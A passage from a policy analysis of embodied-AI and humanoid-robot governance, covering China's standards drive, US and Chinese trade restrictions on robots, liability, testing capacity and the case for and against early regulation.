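China had more than 140 humanoid makers and 330 models in 2025, according to Qazinform. By July 2026, MIIT counted more than 400 models, over half of the world's total. Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an MIIT official expected over 100,000 for the full year, Global Times reports. If that is right and production stays at the pace of the second half, China will make another 180,000 humanoids between the start of 2027 and mid-2028, when the ethics standard is due. MIIT will have to decide whether the standard covers robots already sold. Makers could add reminders and an off switch to those robots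 through a software update, but probably not a tamper-proof chip.

Public money has supported much of this growth. *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a policy in which local governments experiment first and the central government later spreads what works. Beijing's city government has a 15-year fund of 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) for AI and robotics, and Shanghai has one for embodied AI that started with 560 million yuan ($77 million). Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn of duplication and wasted money, as happened with electric cars, but note that the same competition eventually produced technical advances. According to CNews, China's planning commission has complained that more than 150 companies are producing too many similar models.

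The state also helps find work for the robots. In June 2026, MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a training programme in real workplaces that aims to build the capacity to deploy about 10,000 robots, Xinhua reports. Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, the form for taking part, gives the example of ten robots plugging high-voltage test cables into batteries. They must recognise the parts correctly at least 98% of the time, place the plug within half a millimetre and succeed in at least 99% of attempts, taking no more than 15 seconds each. A national test base for embodied AI also opened in Hangzhou in May.

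A 99% success rate is a good productivity target, but the remaining 1% could include burns to workers as well as plugs that didn't fit. The form has a column for the number of robots but none for injuries, falls or near misses. MIIT could add these columns with little effort, and the workplaces could then supply evidence for its safety standards.

Most humanoids are not yet in people's homes. Xiao Xiangjiang, who chairs a robot company, told China Electronics News that the buyers of general-purpose humanoids are mainly universities, model factories and exhibitors. The newspaper's other interviewees expected humanoids to reach homes later than factories. MIIT's proposed ethics rules may therefore come early enough for most humanoids, though late for some.

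### A promoter that also regulates

MIIT wants the industry to grow, and it also decides how strict many of the rules will be. Its committee sees no conflict between these roles. Yin told Yang that the committee aims to be an "industry-serving" organisation and to move from writing standards to helping companies use them. The professional society that hosts the committee's secretariat says it will use its trade conference and the committee to speed up the industry's growth.

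This closeness has advantages. The ministry can bring battery makers, robot makers, factories and universities into one process, and it can insist on common formats that competitors might never agree on on their own. It knows which requirements companies could meet next year. It also has some interest in strict rules, because a scandal involving a robot and a child would damage the whole industry.

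The danger is greatest when a requirement would slow production. Suppose tests show that most companion robots mishear refusals from stroke patients. A regulator concerned only with users might delay the robots for six months, while a ministry that has just predicted 100,000 robots for the year may find reasons to accept a promise to fix the problem later. UBTech, which sells a companion robot, is helping to write the rule on companionship. None of the reported drafters represents the people who will live with these robots. China Electronics News acknowledged in August that the country's safety standards and testing were lagging.

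The State Administration for Market Regulation, which is separate from MIIT, provides a partial check because it announced the approval of the first six national standards. MIIT could strengthen this check by letting that agency choose the laboratories and publish the results. The drafting group should include care workers and disabled people, and the public should have much longer than a week to comment on the actual text.

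Outsiders would still need to know how the robots perform after sale. Liu's complaint that deployment information is missing also applies to the February standard system. Yin says the committee plans an accident database and a safety-based market access system, which would be a large improvement if researchers could use the database. If only officials can see it, the public will have to trust the same ministry to report bad news about an industry it is trying to build.

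China is well placed to publish better accident figures for humanoids than the United States does for self-driving cars. By May 2026, more than 100 companies had assigned codes to some 28,000 humanoids on the committee's platform, which is meant to track each robot from production to disposal. If makers also had to report each robot's working hours and type of workplace, MIIT could publish quarterly accident rates for factories, hospitals and homes without revealing anything about individual owners.

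## American import bans and Chinese export licences

Chinese accident figures would also be useful abroad, because foreign laboratories and companies use Chinese robots. But in the second half of 2026, the American and Chinese governments both restricted trade in robots on national security grounds. These restrictions affect which robots safety researchers can buy, which faults makers can correct and how freely engineers in the two countries can share technical information.

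| Date | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | The American communications regulator lists "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" as a security risk | New models cannot get the authorisation they need for import or sale |
| 28 October 2026 | President Trump signs Proclamation 11077 on robotics and industrial machinery | Trade negotiations begin, with no new tariffs or quotas yet |
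| 30 November 2026 | China announces export controls on certain legged robots, joints, software and technologies | Exporters need licences from 29 December |

### How the American listing works

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. The FCC normally checks that a device doesn't cause radio interference. It also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, and nothing on that list can get a new authorisation. The FCC (2026) explains that it cannot change the list on its own. It added robots because a group of agencies convened by the White House had determined the day before that robots were a threat.

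According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, an advanced robotic device is a machine that moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a person and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. Humanoids, robot dogs and most robot vacuum cleaners qualify. Self-driving cars, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial arms are exempt.

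According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot is "foreign-produced" unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If a Californian company builds a humanoid from parts costing $20,000, including $8,000 of foreign joints and batteries, the American share is 60% and the robot is foreign-produced. To avoid the listing, the company would have to replace more than $1,000 of the foreign parts with American ones now, or more than $3,000 from 2029. Parts from an ally such as Japan would still count as foreign.

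The listing applies only to new models. Shops can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, and owners can keep using their robots. The maker of a new foreign model can ask the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, for conditional approval. It must apply by 1 January 2028, disclose its ownership and supply chain, and commit to hiring, factory space and investment in the United States.

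The department approved robot lawnmowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna on 9 September and warehouse robots from India's ANSCER on 18 September, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. Neither approval has an expiry date. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports further approvals for four American companies and one South Korean company, so none of the first seven approved companies is Chinese. A company can lose its approval if it made false statements or doesn't follow its manufacturing plan, according to National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters*.

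Proclamation 11077 could affect far more products, since it also covers fixed machinery and parts. It is based on a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that officials must report on the negotiations by about 26 April 2027, after which the president may impose tariffs or quotas. A tariff on joints could make robots more expensive even for American companies that assemble them in the United States.

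### What the American criteria test

The Americans have evidence of security failures. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists three cases that the agencies cited. In early 2026, a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live video, sound and maps of homes. In September 2025, an attack reported to affect Unitree's robots let an intruder take over one machine and search for others nearby. An April 2025 report identified a possible pre-installed "backdoor" in foreign-made robot dogs that could let somebody watch the camera feed and control the robot.

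These are also problems of physical safety and privacy. An attacker can make a humanoid fall on a child or use its camera to see people undressed. Yet the listing depends on what a robot can do, how much it weighs and where its parts come from, not on how well it resists such attacks. A humanoid with 70% American components is not covered even if it is easy to hijack, while a well-protected German one needs an approval.

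The Department of War looks at security risks case by case. According to Mintz, it also considers the resilience of the supply chain and the company's commitment to manufacturing in the United States. None of these published criteria covers how hard the robot can hit someone, how it falls or whether it seeks consent before touching people. A conditional approval is therefore not evidence that the robot is safe for a family to have at home.

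### Each government's reasons

The American agencies gave two reasons for the listing: foreign robots create a cybersecurity risk, and dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes their warning that hostile actors could use robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer" the machines.

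Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing accused the United States of protectionism. The approval process gives this accusation some support, because a promise to build a factory in Texas doesn't make a robot's software harder to hack, although it does address the worry about supply. Jacobs's *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters* reports that American officials have cited China's control of rare-earth minerals as an example of how a country can use key components for political ends. China's decision to require export licences for robot joints will probably strengthen that argument.

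China's Ministry of Commerce says the items it will control have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. It describes the licences as normal international practice and says they help meet China's non-proliferation obligations. Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) reports that China gave advance notice to the governments with which it has export-control dialogues.

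Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) lists the criteria for finished robots, including a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries, stable operation at 55°C or −30°C, radio or satellite communication, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, and the ability to climb a 30-centimetre obstacle. The newspaper says a robot need meet only one of them for the controls to apply. Read literally, this would cover almost every legged robot with Wi-Fi. But Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, expects many of Unitree's small robot dogs to be unaffected, according to Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs*. The ministry needs to clarify how the criteria combine.

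China mostly exempts finished humanoids from export licences, provided they can't be converted into a controlled type of robot. Head Topics attributes the exemption to the Chinese government's view that humanoids have limited military potential. But Song Zhongping, a Chinese military expert, told Global Times that they could carry supplies in battle or be turned into lethal weapons. The exemption may also reflect China's wish to sell humanoids abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the rules are meant to allow sales of ordinary robots while keeping control of high-performance ones, core components and software.

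Like the American criteria, the Chinese ones don't measure whether a robot is safe around people. The weight limit is there because of the robot's possible military use, although a heavier robot also does more damage when it falls. A licence would not show that anyone had tested how the robot falls.

### Security updates for robots already in use

The listing almost made existing robots less secure. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers from using the usual procedures to modify equipment on the Covered List, including equipment the FCC had already authorised. A Chinese company that discovered its robots could be hijacked could therefore have been unable to send American owners a fix.

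The FCC waived this rule for robots on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, its *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) allows software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including those that close security holes or keep the robot working. The FCC seems to have learned from its December 2025 listing of foreign drones, when a similar waiver took a month to arrive.

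An update that helps a household robot detect people should qualify for the waiver, because it reduces harm to consumers. It is less clear whether an update that adds a new ability would qualify. If the FCC lets the waiver lapse in 2029, owners will have to either keep using robots with known faults or give them up. Leaving a known vulnerability unpatched serves no security purpose, so the FCC should make the waiver permanent for security and safety corrections.

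Hardware is a bigger problem. *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* explains that makers need a separate waiver for hardware changes to models already on sale. If a robot falls because a joint is too weak, the maker can use software to reduce the load it carries, but cannot fit a stronger joint to the robots it sells in the United States without a waiver. The FCC could solve this by quickly approving replacement parts that correct a documented hazard and don't add a new radio or camera.

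### University laboratories and Unitree robots

American researchers use Unitree's humanoids partly because they are cheap. An Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews gives experimental robot surgery as an example. Unitree says in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its existing major products remain authorised in the United States despite the FCC restrictions, but warns that future models may not be able to enter the country (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

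Chinese analysts quoted in the same article predict that the restrictions will slow American robotics research. The prediction is plausible, although the analysts have an obvious reason to make it and the article appeared three days after the listing, too soon to measure any effect. If Unitree keeps releasing new models, an American laboratory in 2029 may still be testing balance on a robot designed in 2026. Its results would be less useful to people in other countries who work beside newer machines. Unitree would also lose independent testers who might find faults in those machines.

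Researchers can still import new models, but only in limited circumstances. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* says that an organisation may import small batches of unauthorised devices for development and testing if nobody markets or sells them. This may not help a university that has to buy its robots from a dealer. In July, the FCC also proposed cutting the research allowance for foreign robots from 4,000 units to 40, according to K&L Gates. Forty robots would be plenty for one laboratory, but few for a study of rare failures. If each ran for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures would still be about one per 13,000 hours.

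American universities can switch to domestic robots, which would direct some of their spending to companies that American regulators can supervise more easily. The FCC should still let accredited safety laboratories import new foreign models, provided the laboratories keep the robots off public networks. The laboratories could then look for the backdoors that worry the government.

### Explaining why a robot fell

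China's controls on technology may matter more to safety research than its controls on finished robots. The technology controls cover ten kinds of technology designed for legged robots, including dexterous hands, compliant joints, methods for combining data from several sensors, and human-machine interaction. They also cover four kinds of software, including simulators and systems for training models. Technology for controlling motion is exempt when used for basic research. A Chinese university might therefore be free to help an American one study how robots keep their balance, but need a licence to share the sensor technology that detects people. Much will depend on how broadly the ministry interprets the exemption.

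If an American university finds that a joint in its Chinese robot dog overheats and makes the robot collapse, it can publish the result and warn other owners. The manufacturer can probably respond by advising owners to rest the robot every half hour and sending an update that enforces this. But it may need a licence to explain the joint's design, and possibly another to export a better one. The controls cover specially designed joints that produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of joint weight. A two-kilogram joint producing 250 newton-metres would exceed both limits, while a three-kilogram joint with the same torque would exceed only the first.

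Basic incident data is easier to share. A report of how many hours a robot worked, what it was doing and who was hurt contains none of the listed technologies, and the American measure restricts equipment, not information. But companies may become more reluctant to share them. The American agencies used published flaws in Chinese robots to justify the listing, so a Chinese manufacturer might expect an honest report to be used against it. This is a prediction, but Cruise's omissions after its San Francisco crash show how a company can behave when it fears losing access to a market.

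### Keeping safety work separate

Trade restrictions can unintentionally disrupt standards work. After Washington restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, American firms were unsure whether they could discuss technology at standards meetings that Huawei attended. The Commerce Department changed the rule in 2020 to let them take part. China's controls could create similar uncertainty in the ISO group on balancing robots, for instance if a Chinese engineer wanted to explain how a controller prevents falls. The Chinese ministry could avoid this by stating that contributions to international safety standards don't need a licence.

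ISO can also reduce the problem by concentrating on tests. Engineers can agree on how hard to push a robot and what counts as a fall, and can compare accident rates, without revealing how any company's controller works. It is harder to separate safety from trade when they investigate a particular accident, because the explanation may involve technology that a government wants to protect.

Complete separation is therefore unrealistic, but the update waiver and the exemption for basic research show that both governments can make exceptions. They will have to keep doing so if the restrictions spread. American tariffs are possible, and UNN's *China is introducing export controls on certain robots* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry proposed controls in October on 40 technologies in fields including AI.

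The dialogue on AI that the two governments announced in September 2026 would be a good place to negotiate such exceptions. If it covers robots, hijacking would be a sensible first subject. The governments could agree to warn each other privately about serious flaws and give the manufacturer a fixed time to correct them before publication. Both would have reason to cooperate, since a flaw that lets a stranger control a Unitree robot in an American home is likely to affect robots in Chinese homes too. Neither would have to reveal how to build a better robot.

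## What the cases share, where they differ and what obstructs coordination

Most ways of vouching for embodied AI rely mainly on evidence from the company that makes the machine, so a guarantee provides little assurance unless someone else can check that evidence and act when it is wrong. For example, even if the US and Chinese governments warned each other about robots that strangers can hijack, they would depend on manufacturers to find and disclose the flaws.

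### Nine cases side by side

| Case | What the guarantee covers | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | After an update | Who pays for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International standard for balancing robots (draft) | Agreed requirements for industrial hazards | Maker | Maker, or a laboratory it hires | Unclear until the text is final | Maker, under contract or liability law |
| Mathematical proof | A written rule, if the model's assumptions hold | Maker or researchers | A program checks the proof; people must check the assumptions | Valid only if the safety controller, its sensors and the assumptions still hold | Nobody, unless a law or contract names someone |
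| Tests of a robot's values | Past answers to set questions | Model makers and universities | Other researchers, if they have access | Old scores may no longer apply | Nobody |
| British authorisation of self-driving cars (mostly not in force) | Driving as safe as a careful and competent driver's, in listed conditions | Company | The minister's officials | Company must keep the car up to standard | Insurer first, then whoever was at fault |
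| American crash reporting | Nothing about safety, but certain crashes become known | Company | Federal officials, afterwards | No approval necessary | Company, under liability law, plus fines for bad reports |
| European machinery rules | Legal requirements for the whole machine | Maker | Maker, plus a notified body for some learned safety functions | Maker reassesses and tells the notified body about relevant changes | Maker, and the supplier of a defective model |
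| Household humanoids in America | Whatever the maker promises | Maker | Nobody has to before sale | No approval necessary | Maker, if the victim can prove a case |
| China's proposed ethics rules | Disclosure, consent to intimate touch, limits on dependence | Probably the maker | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| American and Chinese trade restrictions | National security criteria, not safety around people | Company seeking approval or a licence | Government departments | American waiver allows protective software updates until at least 2029 | Company may lose its approval, but victims get no compensation |

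Britain's scheme comes closest to a complete guarantee, though it covers only driving. One company will have to keep the car up to standard through every update, and an insurer will pay the victim before anyone settles who was at fault. A mathematical proof offers more certainty about a much narrower claim, but if one of its assumptions is false, the proof alone gives an injured person no one to seek compensation from.

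The last column mostly covers injuries, and no row lists much that would help a woman whose robot ignored her wishes without hurting her. China's ministry is the only authority in the table that proposes requiring robots to ask before intimate contact, but it has not said who would compensate her if the robot failed to ask.

### What existing rules leave out

Perlo and colleagues rated how well existing American, British and EU policies cover 12 risks for conventional robots, self-driving cars and virtual agents. Of the 36 ratings, 16 indicate a significant lack of any framework. Fifteen of these are for job losses, inequality, concentration of power, emotional attachment and the transformation of society across all three technologies, and the other is for misinformation from self-driving cars. Physical harm, privacy, discrimination and liability all have at least partial coverage. In the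 version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (2025), Perlo, Robey and colleagues also judge existing policies insufficient.

The ratings probably make people look better protected than they are. Some policies exist on paper but don't protect anybody yet, including most of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Perlo and colleagues also saw promise in AV STEP, the American programme for assessing self-driving cars, which the government has since withdrawn. And a household humanoid resembles all three technologies but doesn't fit the rules for any of them, since the rules for conventional robots are mostly written for factories and the rules for cars are written for roads.

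Perlo and colleagues recommend more safety research, compulsory certification, industry-led standards, clearer liability and preparation for economic and social effects. The nine cases support all five recommendations, but some of the recommendations depend on others. Certification needs tests and a pass mark. Nobody has yet published a method for testing how well a humanoid balances, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds little consensus on how much risk is acceptable in homes and public places. Research could supply the tests, but money alone won't be enough if universities can't get access to the models and robots.

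Perlo and colleagues hope that industry can develop standards faster than large international bodies. Manufacturers already play a large part in ISO's work on balancing robots, but that work will still take about three years because national bodies have to agree. China's committee seems to have taken about 18 months to produce its first six standards. Some of the difference may be time that outsiders would have used to object.

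Their proposals on liability are more concrete. They want legislators to define roles like Britain's authorised self-driving entity for other machines, although they admit that care robots, unlike cars, don't have a century of law to build on. They also discuss Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, and raise the option of banning embodied AI wherever nobody could intervene. A strict ban would rule out driverless taxis, since no remote operator can take over in the last half second before a collision. A right to stop the robot and complain to a person afterwards would be more practical.

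None of the cases in the table includes preparations for widespread job losses. The closest is China's August draft guideline, which calls for standards on assessing the social impact of humanoids, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026). Such an assessment might predict that a warehouse will need fewer packers, but it wouldn't provide income for those who lose their jobs.

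### Three kinds of delay

Liu argues that the biggest risk is the delay before public institutions notice such harms and deal with them. Observational lag is the time before the use of robots and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified warning to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the people affected. In Liu's view, a new legal duty, a formal review or delivered support ends a lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations don't.

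These definitions let readers compare institutions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the San Francisco crash. AV STEP went from proposal to withdrawal in 17 months without changing anyone's obligations.

The cases most strongly support Liu's complaint about visibility. Robotaxi companies don't have to report their mileage under the federal crash-reporting order. Agility has disclosed its humanoids' total working hours, but not the hours per robot. Effects on jobs are even harder to see. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over moving goods inside a warehouse while people continue to pick and pack. Employment statistics still show the same number of warehouse workers, even if their hours and tasks have changed.

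He therefore wants large users, integrators and platform operators to report regularly where robots work, which model version they run, how many hours they operate, which tasks they affect and what happens to the workforce. He suggests, as an illustration, that a review be triggered if a warehouse operator's robot hours rise by more than 20% within a year and workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. A review would also be triggered if one platform controlled more than half the automated capacity in a regional market.

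An annual trigger can miss steady change. If robot hours grew by 18% a year and workers' hours fell by 9% a year, neither would ever cross its threshold, but after five years robot hours would have more than doubled and workers' hours would be down by 38%. A second trigger based on three-year totals would fix this. Liu's examples mainly concern employment and market power, so a regulator would need others for injuries and for contact that somebody had refused.

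Once a review begins, workers might get advance notice and retraining. Employer contributions or charges linked to robot use would finance adjustment funds for retraining, wage insurance and local support. A charge of $1 an hour on Digit's 65,000 recorded hours would have raised $65,000, too little to insure many people's wages. Liu acknowledges that too high a charge could discourage the adoption of useful robots.

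Reporting also works only if companies tell the truth. In the Cruise case, regulators were uninformed more because the company left out the most important fact than because statistics were slow. Liu proposes auditable data and outside verification, and the cases suggest adding large penalties for omissions.

### Rules slower than products

Liu's argument builds on the pacing problem, the growing gap between how fast technology changes and how slowly the law adapts. This problem is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easiest to shape before its consequences are known, but by the time they are visible, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change.

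Balancing robots illustrate the pacing problem. ISO noted in its proposal for a safety standard that the machines were already in use, yet the standard is not due until 2028. After that, a supplier that released a new model every year could release five before ISO had to review the standard.

Regulators have a little extra time because robots are physical machines. Liu points out that robots need capital, maintenance and changes to the workplace, so they may spread more slowly than their software improves. Software updates are harder to regulate because they can change thousands of installed robots overnight.

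One remedy is to put lasting duties in law and leave technical details to a named body. The law can forbid a robot to keep lifting someone who has refused, while the body revises the test scenarios and pass marks every few months. The body should publish its reasons for each change, because outsiders will have little time to object.

Regulators can also monitor robots at work. At a summit in Singapore in May 2026, industry and academic speakers favoured continuous testing and monitoring over one-time certification, MLex (2026) reports. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company that is piloting robots there, says it solves problems in simulation and with a few machines before it uses hundreds. This is sensible, but a trial with a few machines can miss a rare fault. The regulator should set the number of fault-free hours a company needs before it expands, and require it to restart the count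 after a major update.

### Several regulators for one robot

*Physical AI*, an article by the law firm CMS, lists seven areas of EU law under which a single robot can create duties: product safety, AI, liability, IT security, data, data protection and competition. *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes five major EU frameworks that together regulate makers of consumer robots.

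If a care robot bruised a resident while sending video to a remote operator, the product safety agency, the data protection authority and the care inspectorate could all have an interest. Each might see only part of the problem and reasonably decide that its part was minor. The manufacturer might have to describe the same event on three forms.

Merging the agencies would solve this but could remove a useful check. China's industry ministry can coordinate robot makers, factories and standards writers unusually well, but it also promotes the industry it regulates. In the United States, divided authority helped after the Cruise crash because California could act faster than federal officials. It would be better to send a single incident report to every relevant authority and make one responsible for following up. The others should keep their power to act if that one does nothing.

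Rules may also conflict during a manoeuvre. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel at the 2026 congress of SAE, an engineering association that publishes many of the car industry's standards. The panelists observe that a driver may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. They want regulators to require a transparent order of priorities, in which safety can override traffic law, rather than compliance with every rule.

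This is right for an emergency. The other example, briefly exceeding a low speed limit in a car park to avoid obstructing others, is closer to a matter of convenience. Companies should have to get the order of priorities approved in advance and log every exception, so that a regulator can see whether "safety" has become a common excuse for speeding. Most of the panelists worked in industry, and the one invited from a government agency couldn't attend, so the panel is better evidence of what engineers want than of what regulators would accept.

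### Model maker, robot maker and operator

Information about a robot is also split among the companies behind it, and no single company or person has all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that users know best how they will use an AI system and what could go wrong if it failed, but may not know about limitations discovered earlier in the supply chain.

Putting a model into a body makes this worse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model gains when connected to sensors and motors. A chatbot that describes a handrail that isn't there has made a factual error, but a robot making the same error might guide someone's hand towards it. The developer can't detect all such dangers by testing the model alone.

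Li and colleagues give an example of a mismatch between suppliers. They say a model trained on simulated 1080p images will fail if the real camera records only 800 by 600 pixels, less than a quarter as many. "Will fail" is probably too strong, but a person kneeling at the end of an aisle could appear too small to detect. The model maker could truthfully say that its model had passed its tests, the robot maker that the camera worked as specified, and the warehouse that its staff had followed the manual.

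American liability law may not handle such a case well. A litigator writing for CLM, an association for claims and litigation professionals, finds that the three usual grounds for a claim (defective design, manufacturing defect and failure to warn) all apply to household robots, but none fits well. For instance, the design of a robot that runs on a large language model can keep changing after sale.

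Liu wants responsibility to follow control, so that each company answers for its own decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a company as the owner of a system doesn't make it responsible for parts it can't control. This approach is fair to the companies and gives a reason to prevent faults to the company that can do so. But an injured person could spend years finding out which company controlled what.

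Britain's insurer-first rule is better for the victim, and the two approaches can work together. A single insurer or manufacturer could compensate the victim and then recover the money from whichever supplier caused the failure. A small robot maker would need legal backing to recover the money, because a much larger model supplier can refuse to accept liability in its contract or to share technical information.

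The companies also need a common record of what happened. Liu proposes one that links the model version, the components and the integrator's settings to the robot's behaviour. Perlo and colleagues want a "black box" to store the sensor data and, if possible, the robot's reasoning from the minutes before an accident, though they admit that this gives attackers another way to steal data. In a bedroom, the recorder could overwrite itself every few minutes unless the robot detected a fall or the person pressed a button to save the recording.

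### Too few people who can assess a robot

To assess a learned safety function, an examiner has to understand both machine learning and safety engineering. Li and colleagues report that these skills are often not found together, even inside companies. Many companies keep AI development, safety, operations and compliance in separate departments, and mistakes can occur where their work meets.

Outside assessors have the same problem. Perlo and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which now test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate embodied AI. No one seems to have published a count of people who could do this work, so the size of the shortage is uncertain.

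An estimate with invented workloads gives a rough idea of how many assessors a country would need. If a full assessment took one person 12 weeks, a country with 400 humanoid models, roughly the number MIIT counts in China, would need 4,800 weeks of work, or about 110 people for a year at 44 working weeks each. Assessing four major updates a year for each model, at two weeks per update, would require another 73 people. A government could train that many within a few years, but it would compete with robot makers for the same engineers.

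Perlo and colleagues suggest a national testing laboratory, perhaps within an existing AI safety institute. Universities could share its staff and equipment. Safety engineers could learn machine learning there while AI researchers learned how to analyse hazards. The laboratory would need rules on staff moving to and from robot companies, because an examiner hoping for a job with a manufacturer may be reluctant to fail its robot.

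Countries could save work by accepting one another's test results. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that Singapore and ASTM are planning common test methods with two public research bodies. A shared method would let a laboratory in another country repeat a test instead of designing a new one. The United States and China are unlikely to simply accept each other's certificates because of their rivalry, but a common method would still make their results comparable.

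### Reasons to ship first

A company that delays its robot for another year of testing bears the cost immediately, while its competitors sign up customers and collect data. In an invented example, two similar companies each earn $10 million if both test for another year. If only one does, it earns $4 million and its rival $14 million. If neither does, accidents put customers off and each earns $7 million.

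Each company then earns more by shipping early, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both tested. An expected penalty of more than $4 million for skipping the tests would make testing the more profitable choice. If the regulator caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $16 million. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties for what it left out of its reports and briefings.

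Perlo and colleagues expect the prospect of profit from embodied AI to push companies to sell quickly and resist oversight. The lawsuit against Figure AI alleges such pressure, but its claims are unproven. Even the SAE panel, which wants disciplined testing, warns that waiting indefinitely may put a company at a disadvantage. It advises companies to "move deliberately, but move", deploying in stages and developing controls alongside the technology.

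That is good advice for a company whose competitors follow it too. A regulator can help by applying the same test to every company from the same date, so that careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones. Large buyers can have a similar effect without waiting for a law if they refuse to order robots that haven't passed the test.

### The case against early rules

A rule written too early can lock in the wrong design. A compulsory power cut-off would do this for balancing robots, which can fall over when they lose power. American vehicle standards on mirrors had a similar effect, and Zoox needed an exemption for cars that have no human driver to use them. These cases are a good reason not to prescribe parts, but they do little to undermine the case for duties to report injuries or tell the truth about test results.

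Waiting is also risky because, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests, makers may have sold hundreds of thousands of household humanoids by the time regulators know exactly what is wrong with them. Early rules should therefore be easy to correct. For example, a legislature could make a numerical limit expire after three years unless the regulator shows that the limit still works.

Rules can also favour large firms. A €500,000 assessment adds €5,000 to the price of each robot if a company sells 100 of them, but only €50 if it sells 10,000. Large firms may also help write the requirements. Three of China's leading robot makers helped write the proposed ethics rules, according to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*.

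But missing rules hurt small firms too, like the Brno company that has no standard to test its detector against. Carole Franklin, who works on the ISO standard, argues that companies can enter several markets without redesigning their products when national standards match, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Liu would scale the burden of compliance to the size and risk of the deployment. That works for fees and paperwork, but it shouldn't lower the safety threshold, because a small company's robot can do just as much harm when it falls.

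Delay is the most serious objection where a machine is already safer than the people it replaces. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that held elsewhere, then for every 100 such crashes human drivers had on journeys Waymo's cars could have made, 82 would have been avoidable. This is a strong reason to promptly authorise self-driving cars with good records. This reasoning doesn't apply to household humanoids, which have no comparable record, but unnecessary delay would also harm disabled people who could live more independently with a robot. Supervised trials in care homes would let some of them benefit while producing the missing safety evidence.

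Market pressure might make regulation unnecessary. Perlo and colleagues mention that strong safety could become a selling point, as privacy did for Apple. Waymo's publication of its mileage and Agility's attempt to win customers with a safer robot support this. Cruise is a weaker example because a regulator shut it out of its main market.

Markets work best when customers can see the danger and bear its consequences. A warehouse manager who keeps losing staff to injuries can switch suppliers. When Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin, the children at risk were not its customers, and its passengers could not have learned of the danger from crash figures.
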